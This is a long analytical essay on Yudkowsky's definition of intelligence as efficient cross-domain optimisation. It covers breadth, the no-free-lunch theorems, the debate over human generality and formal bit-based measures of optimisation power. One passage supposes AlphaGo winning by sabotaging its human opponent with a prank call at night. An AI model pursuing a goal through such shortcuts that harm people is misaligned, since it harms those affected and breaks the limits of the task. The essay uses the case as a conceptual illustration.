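Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would keep criterion G. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they insist that researchers must be able to assess progress towards whatever a definition describes, and they think a definition that nobody can measure is hardly a definition. They are choosing a goal for a research field, and researchers need to know whether they are getting closer to it. Yudkowsky mainly wants to reason about machines that nobody has built yet, so the lack of a test is less of a problem for him.

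The eight criteria give good reasons not to use IQ, chess ratings or the Turing test to define intelligence in both people and machines. But they don't single out his definition. He listed them after proposing it, and Legg and Hutter's definition, achieving goals in many environments, meets most of them about as well.

### Bees, beavers and Deep Blue

A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky groups Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver, because it was extremely powerful at chess and did nothing else. Deep Blue still shows that a system can have a lot of optimisation power and almost no breadth, but the example no longer separates people from machines in general, because today's language models can translate, write programs and do much more.

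The person in this example learns two new domains and combines them. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, emphasises the learning. Humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they have engineered skyscrapers and worked out special relativity. Nobody is born knowing how to do either. On this view, a system's breadth depends on how many domains it could learn, including ones it knew nothing about at the start. A program with a thousand separate built-in skills would be broad only in a weaker sense. Yudkowsky seems to want the stronger sense, since he expects an intelligent system to cope with things it has never seen and with small changes to the rules.

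Even an agent with a single narrow goal can benefit from combining knowledge across domains. *General intelligence* uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo could have improved its chances by waking Lee with a prank phone call the night before a game, but it could only plan legal Go moves. To think of the call, it would have had to learn that it had a human opponent, that people play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. If it had missed any of these facts, the others would have been useless. A broad optimiser can therefore find plans that combine several domains, which a collection of separate specialists might never find.

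Yudkowsky makes a similar point about conflict, in response to a claim he had occasionally heard, that a tiger can eat you no matter how smart you are. He grants that a person thrown naked into a pit with a tiger, with no time to prepare, is in trouble. The tiger also adapts to its prey, whereas an asteroid won't correct its course after someone nudges it aside. If the person runs, the tiger follows, and if the person climbs a tree, it waits underneath. But if the person comes back with a tank or a piece of poisoned meat, the tiger is helpless, because nothing has prepared it to learn about such things.

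If Kasparov had been free to use any means, he could have beaten Deep Blue in the same way, by kicking the computer off the table. That takes far less optimisation than examining hundreds of millions of moves per second, but Deep Blue couldn't have foreseen or prevented it. If Kasparov wanted to win by the rules of chess, however, kicking the computer would have been a failure. The definition credits an agent for a shortcut only when the shortcut achieves the agent's actual goal.

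### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

No system can be broad enough to do well in every possible world. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods of learning, or of searching for the best option, do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees two days and predicts the third. A forecaster who always expects the third day to be like the second is right about four of the eight possible three-day sequences, and so is one who always expects a change. Every other rule also gets four right, because each pair of days is followed by a wet day in one sequence and a dry day in another.

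The same thing happens when someone searches for the best of a thousand options by trying them one at a time. If every way of assigning scores to the options is equally likely, the searcher can't learn anything about the untried options from the scores of those already tried, so no strategy does better than trying new options at random.

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* accepts the mathematics but questions its relevance to the real world. For every universe where an action gains someone $5, there is another where it loses them $5, but the real universe is far more orderly than most possible universes. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next 70% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts no change is right 70% of the time, and one who always predicts a change is right only 30% of the time. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that people don't operate in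 all possible universes, although they do operate beyond the savanna where they evolved. He described their domain as more like fairly simple processes in an orderly, lawful universe.

A learner can't discover from experience alone which kind of world it is in. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the theorems apply equally to methods that learn how to learn. A forecaster may have noticed that predicting "no change" has worked well so far, but needs a further assumption to conclude that it will keep working. Any method that makes meaningful predictions therefore has to start with some bias that doesn't come from the data.

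Hutter has long favoured a bias towards simplicity. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for a universal bias of this kind and describe an algorithm that performs well on all structured (that is, compressible) problems under reasonable assumptions. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 are compressible because a short program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. An agent with this bias can be usefully broad because it can learn any pattern that has a short description, whatever the pattern is about.

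This breadth has a drawback. Ebtekar and Hutter note that a learner biased towards short programs can compete with every computable learner, but only up to a "constant", which can be large when the other learner is a specialist with relevant background information. They propose favouring programs that are short for someone who already has all the existing information. This makes simplicity depend on the learner's starting point, which suits a human or a machine in the real world better than an absolute standard.

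The theorems are also narrower than the claim that no method is better than any other. David Wolpert explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that they compare the expected performance of algorithms taken separately. They don't rule out advantages that come from how the errors of different algorithms are related, and he identifies many such "free lunches".

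A specialist can still beat any general intelligence at some problems. *General intelligence* gives an example from cryptography. Someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, a value computed from the string. If the method is secure, nobody can work out the string from the hash. A trivial program that already contains the string can output it, while a far more capable mind can't find it. No mind is perfectly general, but people can learn a much wider range of things than chimpanzees can, and a machine could be much more general than people in the same sense.

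### What counts as a domain

The definition requires optimisation across many domains, but nobody has agreed where one domain ends and another begins. Arbital describes a cognitive domain as an "allegedly compact unit of knowledge" whose ideas interact mainly with one another. Chess fits that description, but so do chess endgames and board games in general.

The way tasks are divided into domains can change which of two programs covers more of them. Suppose one program plays chess, draughts, Go and shogi, and another plays chess and translates French. If every game is a domain, the first program covers four domains and the second covers two. If board games are a single domain, the first covers one and the second still covers two.

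Muehlhauser suggested in a footnote to his 2013 essay that researchers could get round this by agreeing on a standard set of preferences and environments and giving each a weight, instead of counting domains. They might give more weight to doing science than to painting abstract art, and more to achieving goals in the solar system than inside a black hole. *The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. It argues that any notion of general learning depends on how likely each task is, so anyone who calls a learner general has assumed a distribution of tasks, even if they don't state it.

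Weights would make the definition much more exact, but Muehlhauser wanted to base them on what people care about. This brings back some of the dependence on humans that Yudkowsky's criterion C was meant to remove. A machine could still score far above any person on tasks that people had chosen, but it would get little credit for excelling at things people don't value or have never thought of.

Researchers could also ask how far apart two domains are. *General intelligence* treats this as a question of how much a natural design for a system that can do one thing would have to change for it to do another. A system that can drive blue cars would need only a tiny change to drive red ones. But a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly and still be far from able to do everything a human can. Even superhuman Go turned out not to require general intelligence, contrary to some serious predictions.

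The wiki entry argues that people tend to underestimate what different tasks have in common. Steering a ship and forging an anvil both involve planning actions in stages and correcting movements along the way, though they would have seemed completely different to an ancient Greek. People may be better than chimpanzees at both because they are better at this planning and correcting. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* also gives the opposite view. Chess programs can't play Go and AlphaGo can't drive a car, so perhaps specialised designs would be more natural or efficient, and people use general intelligence for everything only because it is all they have.

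*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* starts from Yudkowsky's phrase and asks whether a general optimiser has to be one thing or could be a combination of many narrow optimisers. The definition doesn't imply either view, since both kinds would count as intelligent if they steered outcomes equally well with the same resources. The answer matters a great deal for forecasts, though. If general intelligence depends mostly on one mechanism, an AI that improves at engineering will probably improve at understanding people too, but if it depends on many, the AI may not.

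Measuring the distance between domains is therefore better than counting them, but the distances probably depend on the system. Two tasks that are close together for a human brain might be far apart for a machine with a different design. Without an agreed map of domains, people can make only some comparisons with confidence. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is broader however anyone draws the boundaries. When each can do things the other can't, someone has to decide how much each ability matters.

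### The argument over whether people are general

The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that even people have general intelligence. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports a talk in which he described humans as highly specialised and added that the only problems people can imagine are the ones they can imagine. He went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that the concept makes no sense because it really refers to human-level intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

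Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems force any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argues that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so with enough time, memory and data it could in principle learn anything computable. He is impressed that people could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

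LeCun answered in February 2026, in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and two others. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and they argue that it wouldn't matter much if brains were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The number of possible problems is enormous. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> rules for turning the inputs into a yes-or-no answer, a number with 309 digits. The paper also argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

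Both sides are right about their own sense of "general", but neither sense is much use for comparing minds. Almost all of those 2<sup>1,024</sup> rules are patternless lists of answers, and being unable to learn them is hardly a weakness. Hassabis's sense is too broad to explain what is special about people, because an ordinary home computer could also carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Yudkowsky's definition needs only a comparison, and people optimise across more domains than bees, beavers or Deep Blue. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

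Another of their arguments against generality as a goal for AI is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist should win. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is an argument about budgets, and it assumes that each task needs its own effort. Tasks often overlap, as driving blue cars and driving red cars do, and then effort spent on one also helps with the other. The argument is stronger when the tasks have little in common. It explains why a chess program can beat a broader system that uses the same resources, but Yudkowsky never required a general intelligence to be the best at everything.

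LeCun's point about imagination is more troublesome for the definition. If people can't see their own blind spots, any list of domains they draw up will consist mostly of things they can understand, and they will look broad when measured against it. Bats navigate by echolocation, so a list written by bats might divide echolocation into dozens of domains. People would probably still count as broader than Deep Blue on a different list, because the difference is so large, but the choice of list might change how they compare with an AI that has very different strengths.

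### Replacing the word "intelligence"

*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* says that readers who object to this definition of intelligence can replace the word with "efficient cross-domain optimisation" wherever it appears, because the argument doesn't depend on which definition they prefer. It compares this to the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says yes, because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air, and Barry says no, because he means an experience in someone's brain. They agree about what happens in the forest, so once they say what they mean without using the word "sound", they have nothing left to argue about.

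This defence works well against some objections. Yudkowsky debated the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought that calling computers intelligent was bad because it would encourage people to act more mechanically. Yudkowsky asked whether a program would still not count as intelligent if it built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and started constructing a Dyson sphere. He later concluded that it hardly matters what anyone calls something that powerful. Even if Lanier were right about how people should use the word, they would still have to deal with the program.

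*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses the term "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with other good qualities, such as honesty and carefulness. Those associations vary between cultures and can mislead even experts. For example, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. People would not be tempted to draw that conclusion about a "superoptimizer" whose only goal was to make paperclips.

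However, the replacement also weakens arguments that depend on evidence about intelligence in the ordinary sense. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* says that this kind of intelligence let humans dominate all other species. With the new definition, the claim becomes that humans dominate because each of them is good at efficient cross-domain optimisation. That may well be true, but someone could reply that much of this dominance comes from language and the knowledge people inherit from earlier generations. Findings about IQ or expert forecasts of "human-level intelligence" don't automatically apply to efficient cross-domain optimisation either. Anyone who uses them has to show that they apply, just as Hall would have had to show that his evidence about human criminals applied to machines.

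The longer phrase is still vague. Albert and Barry could settle their dispute because anyone can check for "vibrations in the air". To apply "efficient cross-domain optimisation", people still have to decide what counts as a domain and how to compare the resources that systems use. Two people could both adopt the phrase and still disagree about which of two AI systems is more intelligent.

Finally, a definition can be clear and still describe the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example is a 2010 definition of self-improvement by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, which requires an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Such a system's complexity provably grows only very slowly, as the logarithm of time. But that limits how powerful a real machine could make itself only if the machine has to become more complex in this sense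 to do impressive things, and Yudkowsky thinks it plainly doesn't. His own definition has to pass the same test. If someone argues that a machine with a great deal of efficient cross-domain optimisation would be dangerous, the phrase doesn't have to match ordinary usage, but it must describe an ability that real machines could have and that would let them do the dangerous things.

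## Measuring optimisation in bits

Of the three parts of Yudkowsky's definition, optimisation is the only one for which he gave a formula. It needs the agent's preference ordering and a baseline distribution, meaning the chance of each outcome if the agent were not acting. An observer looks at what the agent achieved, then adds up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome the agent likes at least as much. If the total is *P*, then

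optimisation power = −log₂ *P* = log₂(1/*P*) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses an example with eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline and the agent gets the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so *P* is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. The worst would score 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good.

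In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses logarithms because optimisers often achieve results that would be extremely unlikely by chance. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random, for example, would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result scores just under 40. Logarithms also allow the scores for independent achievements to be added, so an agent that forces ten independent switches into the right position gets ten bits.

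Agents choose actions, often without being sure what outcome an action will lead to. An action's score is therefore the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. With the same eight outcomes, an action that has a 3/4 chance of the second best and a 1/4 chance of the worst scores 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 = 1.5 bits. Picking one of the eight outcomes at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a score of zero means getting the worst outcome rather than having no effect.

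The word "power" is also a little misleading, because power in physics is energy per unit of time, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't include time. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page from a group that studies the theory of agents, reserves "optimization power" for bits per unit of time.

Yudkowsky relates his measure to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Forcing a switch from an unknown position into a known one removes one bit of entropy from it, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. People still gain by this because they care about the switch and not about the photon. If an agent's preferences also covered every photon, and were as disordered as a random list, it could never make a net gain.

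### Predicting the destination but not the route

The measure started from a puzzle about prediction that Yudkowsky describes in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak chess player asked to guess Kasparov's next move can only look for a good move, and would guess the same one for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. The player can still believe that Kasparov is better. That belief is a prediction about how the game will end, and it could be false.

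The passenger whose friend is driving to the airport can likewise predict only the destination, and would be just as confident of it if the friend lived in another part of the city. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agency, applies the measure to this example by comparing the friend with a driver who turns at random at every junction. Suppose there are ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and 60 of the 59,049 possible routes reach the airport in time. A random driver would get there in time about once in 984 trips, so a friend who does so scores almost 10 bits.

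This calculation assumes that the friend wants to reach the airport, but Yudkowsky also wants to be able to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. When he outlined his approach a few weeks earlier in *Optimization* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson commented that without a narrow prior, any behaviour fits some set of preferences. The lottery machine that supposedly wanted to draw its own winning numbers is an example.

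Yudkowsky answers that talk of preferences has to shorten the description of what happens. Describing one drive turn by turn takes 15.8 bits, because there are 59,049 possible routes. If the listener already knows that the friend will reach the airport in time, only 60 routes are left, and specifying one takes 5.9 bits. This saves 9.9 bits per trip, the same as the friend's score. But telling the listener about the friend's goal and competence also takes bits. If it takes 50, five trips save slightly less than that, and six save more.

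A record of 30 coin tosses takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence doesn't shorten the description, because stating what the mind wanted takes the same 30 bits. A coin that always lands heads can be described briefly without mentioning desires. Yudkowsky thinks that talk of optimisation is useful when an observer can predict a narrow result but not the steps towards it, and has no simpler explanation.

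One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place, the hole at the bottom of the machine, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Others replied that anyone who knows how the ball behaves at each bumper can predict where it will finish without considering goals. They added that the ball will stay on a ledge if it lands on one, and that gravity never makes water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. The friend, however, will drive away from the airport for a while to avoid a closed road.

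Another reader raised a case that is harder to dismiss, pointing out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets people predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This reader concluded that the airport drive is an ordinary example of a control system. A thermostat does score a few bits under the formula, but Yudkowsky can accept that because he requires breadth as well as optimisation before he calls anything intelligent.

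He also says that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* supplied a necessary qualification. If any optimiser in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The observer has to compare how likely this particular result is with an optimiser and without one. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) contains the broader complaint that this is just the ordinary rule for inferring anything from evidence, applied to a vague phenomenon, and doesn't help anyone track the pace of AI development.

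### Rare results and hard problems

In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader called Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song, which would last a little over a minute at a common sound quality.

Only two strings solve the first task, all 0s and all 1s. Two out of 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings is a probability of 1 in 2<sup>9,999,999</sup>, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. A pleasant song scores fewer bits because many more strings qualify. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, while writing a song takes what most people would call intelligence.

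Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program immediately and don't notice the work of finding it. A mind that missed the pattern and could only submit whole strings to a box that returned "right" or "wrong" would find the first task harder, and might also find songs easy. Another commenter pointed out that if the box gave partial credit, an optimiser could correct the first string one bit at a time but would still struggle with the song.

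Yudkowsky therefore separates optimisation power from what he calls impressiveness, which depends on how people search for solutions. For example, Deep Blue's programmers solved the problem of chess once, by writing the program, and its hundredth win may impress people no more than its first. The program still has to find good moves in every game, and the formula counts its optimisation power each time.

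A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes the same objection with two kinds of puzzle. One is to find the *y* for which *x* + *y* = *z*, given *x* and *z*. The other is to find true and false values that make a complicated logical formula true. A random guess can be equally likely to solve a puzzle of either kind, in which case their solutions score the same number of bits. But any calculator can solve the first by subtraction, while the second can be too hard for the best programs. The commenter thinks a definition that scores the two equally isn't very useful.

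Yudkowsky meant bits on a single problem to be only one part of measuring intelligence, so this objection is not decisive. The two programs differ in breadth, because people can translate far more problems into logical formulas than into subtraction. Efficiency distinguishes a program that calculates the answer from one that tries every possibility, although dividing bits by resources has its own difficulties. The objection does show that people can learn little from a large number of bits until they know what the problem was.

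*How to measure optimisation power* also distinguishes how rare a solution is from how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, is nothing to be afraid of. A commenter answered that this mismatch comes from the problem, not from a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of what is possible, one bit is enough to find one of them, and a hundred more bits can add at most 1%. That seems right, but anyone worried about what an AI might do needs to know both how rare its solutions are and how good they are.

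### The world without the agent

A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two adjacent buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first seems to count as far more bits of optimisation, because the measure depends only on which outcome occurs, not on how the agent achieved it.

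How many more bits the first button earns than the second depends on the baseline. Suppose that without the agent, nobody would press anything, and the best world would have a chance of 1 in 2<sup>1,000</sup>. Pressing the first button then earns 1,000 bits. But if the baseline is somebody pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of 1/2, so pressing the first button earns one bit, and getting the taco, the worse of the two outcomes, earns none. The commenter acknowledges that a good baseline could also reflect how much harder it is to get a taco in the desert than in Berkeley, but thinks that finding such a baseline is nearly the whole problem.

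Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, could not find a satisfactory way to specify the world without the optimiser. Its matter could be gone, or still there but doing nothing, or the optimiser could never have existed. These baselines can give very different measurements. In the airport example, if the baseline is the friend turning at random, getting there in time is worth almost 10 bits. If the baseline is that the friend never existed, the passenger would have taken a taxi, and if taxis get there in time on 95% of trips, the friend's success is worth 0.07 bits.

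Demski's more basic objection is that constructing the baseline requires knowing in advance which part of the world is the agent. The passenger doesn't believe that the friend would miss the airport after a few random turns, because a competent friend would correct for them. The baseline therefore requires the passenger to ignore the friend's competence but still use everything else they know about the city. Identifying the agent is easy when it is a friend in a car, but much less so when it is evolution or a forest fire, which Altair also wanted to count as optimisers. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding agents.

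A commenter suggested to Altair a baseline in which random noise replaces the agent's output. For an AI that can affect the world only through a network connection, the baseline is whatever would happen if it sent random signals. This separates intelligence from physical power. A paralysed person doesn't score lower for being unable to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain, random or otherwise, would raise it. The proposal also helps with Hanson's worry that wealth and power, too, let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who chose at random would still have a billionaire's options, so the score would reflect only how well the billionaire chose among them.

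Altair was not convinced, because random outputs can do a lot of damage. A car whose controls receive random signals jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no driver stays where it is. The commenter replied that a car under completely unintelligent control is the one that jerks around. Altair and the commenter seem to want to measure different things. Random output is a sensible baseline for measuring how well an agent chooses, but the agent's absence is a better one for measuring what difference it makes to the world. A surgeon whose patients do no better than they would without surgery scores zero against the second baseline, but would still score well against the first.

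Some commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* object to any baseline made of probabilities, because probabilities depend on what the observer knows. Someone who understood an agent perfectly would never be surprised by it, and so might conclude that it wasn't optimising. One reply was that the observer only has to ask how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser. Even a perfectly informed observer can answer that, but two people who disagree about what would happen without the agent will still give it different scores, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

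For chess programs, people can agree to use random legal moves as the baseline and compare scores. No such convention exists for companies, governments or AI systems acting in the world, so a claim that one of them has more bits of optimisation than another means little without a stated baseline.

### What a ranking leaves out

Even with an agreed baseline, the measure loses information because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. It scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2, but it scores half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits.

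Doing nothing has an expected utility of 2.33 and scores 0.72 bits on average. The measure therefore ranks the gamble first, doing nothing second and the guaranteed middle outcome last, while an agent with these utilities would rank them in the opposite order. If the utilities were 0, 1 and 4, the gamble would be the agent's best option, but the scores would not change because the outcomes would still be ranked in the same order.

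Altair noticed in 2012 that the measure also loses information about how much better or worse one outcome is than another. An optimiser that achieves an outcome in the top quarter scores 2 bits, whether the outcomes it missed were slightly better or a thousand times better. It gets no extra credit if the outcomes it avoided were catastrophic.

Altair later came to defend rankings, including in *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023). In his view, optimisation is just movement up a ranking, and only agents need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection involves no such choice, since mutations occur and some of the organisms die. Gradient descent, the method by which developers train most AI models, adjusts a model in whichever direction reduces its errors, without needing a measure of how much a given reduction is worth.

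But a ranking of outcomes is not enough to say how strongly something optimises. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that this usually also takes something like probabilities or a utility function. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares two agents to show why. The first gets the best outcome half the time and the third best the other half. The second sometimes gets the second best and sometimes the fourth best. If the second agent gets the second-best outcome more than half the time, the ranking can't settle which agent does better.

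Time causes a similar problem. An agent may make things worse for a while to improve them later, and without numbers nobody can add up or average how good the successive states were. Yudkowsky's bits would supply the numbers, but looking for the agent with the highest expected total of bits over time means maximising a quantity, much as one would with a utility function. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats this as a reason to doubt that the version based only on rankings is useful.

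### Bringing utilities back in

Altair's own fix in 2012 was to divide the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. The score is positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. A constant positive score means exponential growth, as with compound interest, which Altair thought natural for optimisers that use their gains to make further gains.

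Utility has no natural zero, so the percentage improvement depends on where zero is set. An agent that goes from 10 to 11 in a year improves by 10%. Adding 90 to every utility doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the same improvement then goes from 100 to 101, or 1%. Altair suggested that there might be a natural zero, the point at which an optimiser has no resources and can't do anything. He admitted that the absolute value felt ad hoc and that the formula breaks down at zero. One commenter preferred to subtract the average expected utility of the agent's options and divide by their standard deviation, which works wherever the zero is and whatever the units are.

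In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to add utilities to Yudkowsky's formula. They measure each utility from the worst outcome and ask what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or units either, but it does depend on the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. For example, if the baseline makes utilities of 0, 3 and 4 equally likely, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises that score to 1.58. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought such an addition could make scores arbitrarily low, but under their formula it moves scores towards Yudkowsky's original ones. In either case, a score shouldn't depend on an impossible outcome.

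In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) found a different link between utility and bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things, as Morse code does with a single dot for the letter "e". Wentworth imagines a code designed for a world in which the agent has what it wants. If the agent wants a house, a world with a house gets a short description and a world with a pile of lumber gets a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

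The code assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2<sup>*u*</sup>, where *u* is its utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the values of 2<sup>*u*</sup> are 1, 8 and 16, so the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. An outcome with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to describe, which is 4.64 bits for the worst outcome, 1.64 for the middle one and 0.64 for the best. The guaranteed middle outcome therefore takes 1.64 bits, while the even gamble between the worst and best takes 2.64 on average. This time the guaranteed outcome correctly ranks higher, and its one-bit advantage equals its advantage in expected utility.

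Wentworth proves that for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, there is a code for which maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the outcome's description. That expected length is the sum of two parts, one measuring how unpredictable the world is and the other how far it is from the model the code was designed for. When the agent can't change the first part, pursuing a goal amounts to making the world resemble that model as closely as possible.

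It fails, though, as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. If the utilities are 0, 6 and 8, the agent has the same preferences as before, but the guaranteed outcome now scores two bits more than the gamble. Wentworth notes that the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that the extra bits are the extra units of utility, so counting them adds nothing beyond expected utility.

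### Six conditions and what they allow

In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Optimisation measures*, asked whether any formula could do what they wanted. They were hoping for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which turned a vague notion into a quantity that people could measure in bits. They listed six formal conditions for a score that depends on the baseline, the probabilities an action leads to, and the agent's utilities:

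- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- **Translation.** Adding the same number to all the utilities leaves it unchanged too.
- **Zero.** An action that leaves expected utility where the baseline had it scores zero.
- **Strict monotonicity.** An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
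- **Convex-linearity.** If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the score is halfway between the scores of the two, and similarly for other odds.

A seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird, and in particular shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

Unfortunately, the first six imply nearly that. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is an average of the scores of single outcomes, so each outcome must have a score. Strict monotonicity means that these averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers whose averages rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their units and zero point. Each outcome's score is therefore its utility on another scale. The zero condition fixes the zero point at the baseline's expected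 utility, which leaves only the choice of units.

The scaling condition holds only if the units scale with the utilities. One way to ensure this is to divide the change in expected utility by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, such as the best and the worst. In the three-outcome example, the guaranteed middle outcome raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3, and the gap between best and worst is 4, so it scores 0.17. The gamble scores −0.08. These scores are sensible, but they add no information beyond expected utility.

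MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that a measure satisfying the first six conditions must fail the seventh, since the units could depend on the baseline and the utilities in some subtler way. Yudkowsky's measure is convex-linear, and it satisfies the scaling and translation conditions because it uses only the ranking. It fails the other three. For example, the score jumps when one outcome gradually improves until it ties with another.

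Some of the conditions are also open to dispute. A commenter imagines somebody who wants only money and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so it scores higher by strict monotonicity, even though the robbery may be harder to carry out. The authors replied that people might want to give credit only for useful optimisation, but they agreed that the zero and monotonicity conditions could probably be dropped if someone had a clear enough idea of what to measure instead. Toby and Yudkowsky disagreed over the same issue, because a measure of how much better things get does not also measure how hard it was to improve them.

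### The least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity instead. He first measures disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities from the baseline, regardless of whether anyone likes the result. An action's score is the smallest disturbance needed to do at least as well. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small benefit gets credit only for the small change that would have produced the same benefit.

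MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the three-outcome example, the guaranteed middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. The closest distribution to the baseline that does as well gives the worst outcome a probability of 1/6, the middle one 1/3 and the best 1/2. Its divergence from the baseline, where each outcome has a probability of 1/3, is about 0.14 bits, and this is the score for the guaranteed middle outcome. The even gamble is worse than the baseline, so they score it by the smallest disturbance that would undo the harm, counted as negative, which is −0.02 bits.

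| | Doing nothing | Middle outcome for certain | Even gamble on worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Bits from the ranking alone | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Change as a share of expected utility | 0 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Average description length (shorter is better) | 2.31 | 1.64 | 2.64 |
| Change as a share of the gap from worst to best | 0 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Least disturbance, in bits | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

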